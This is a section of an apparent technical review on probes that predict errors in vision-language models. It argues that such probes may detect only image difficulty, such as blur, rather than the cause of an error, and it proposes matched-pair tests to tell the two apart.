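### What an error predictor may have learned

A probe can predict errors well by measuring how hard an image is. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 blurred images wrong but only 20 of 100 sharp ones. A probe that detects only blur would flag 70 of the 90 errors and correctly predict whether the model was wrong for 75% of the images, the same score as the voting probes on Qwen. Its prediction for the impala photograph would be the same whether the model had answered "ibex" or "fence".

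The network in FailSAE has this limitation by design, since its input describes the image and doesn't include CLIP's answer. Yao and colleagues' probes do use the answer's tokens, but one of their tests suggests the same limitation. The team applied probes trained on ordinary photographs with text to four new situations: text hidden behind white boxes, noisy images, questions about text that wasn't there, and answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Abstention accuracy averaged 0.825. The team reasonably concludes that the probes detect uncertainty in general, but a probe that gives the same warning in all four situations can't show which cause is present.

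Interventions chosen by a predictor don't show what caused an error either. Vo and colleagues used their probes to decide what help each question needed, and GPT-5 supplied it, for example by naming the entity or adding facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most settings, the largest part of the gain came from questions for which GPT-5 provided relevant facts. Such facts would probably help regardless of what caused the error. Supplying them for every question would show how much the probes' diagnosis contributed.

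To test whether a probe detects more than an image's difficulty, an analyst can pair each misclassified image of an impala with a correctly classified one that is equally blurred and that the model labeled with the same confidence. If the probe can't distinguish the images in these pairs, it detects only difficulty. If it can, the analyst can intervene along the probe's direction to test whether the model uses the difference.
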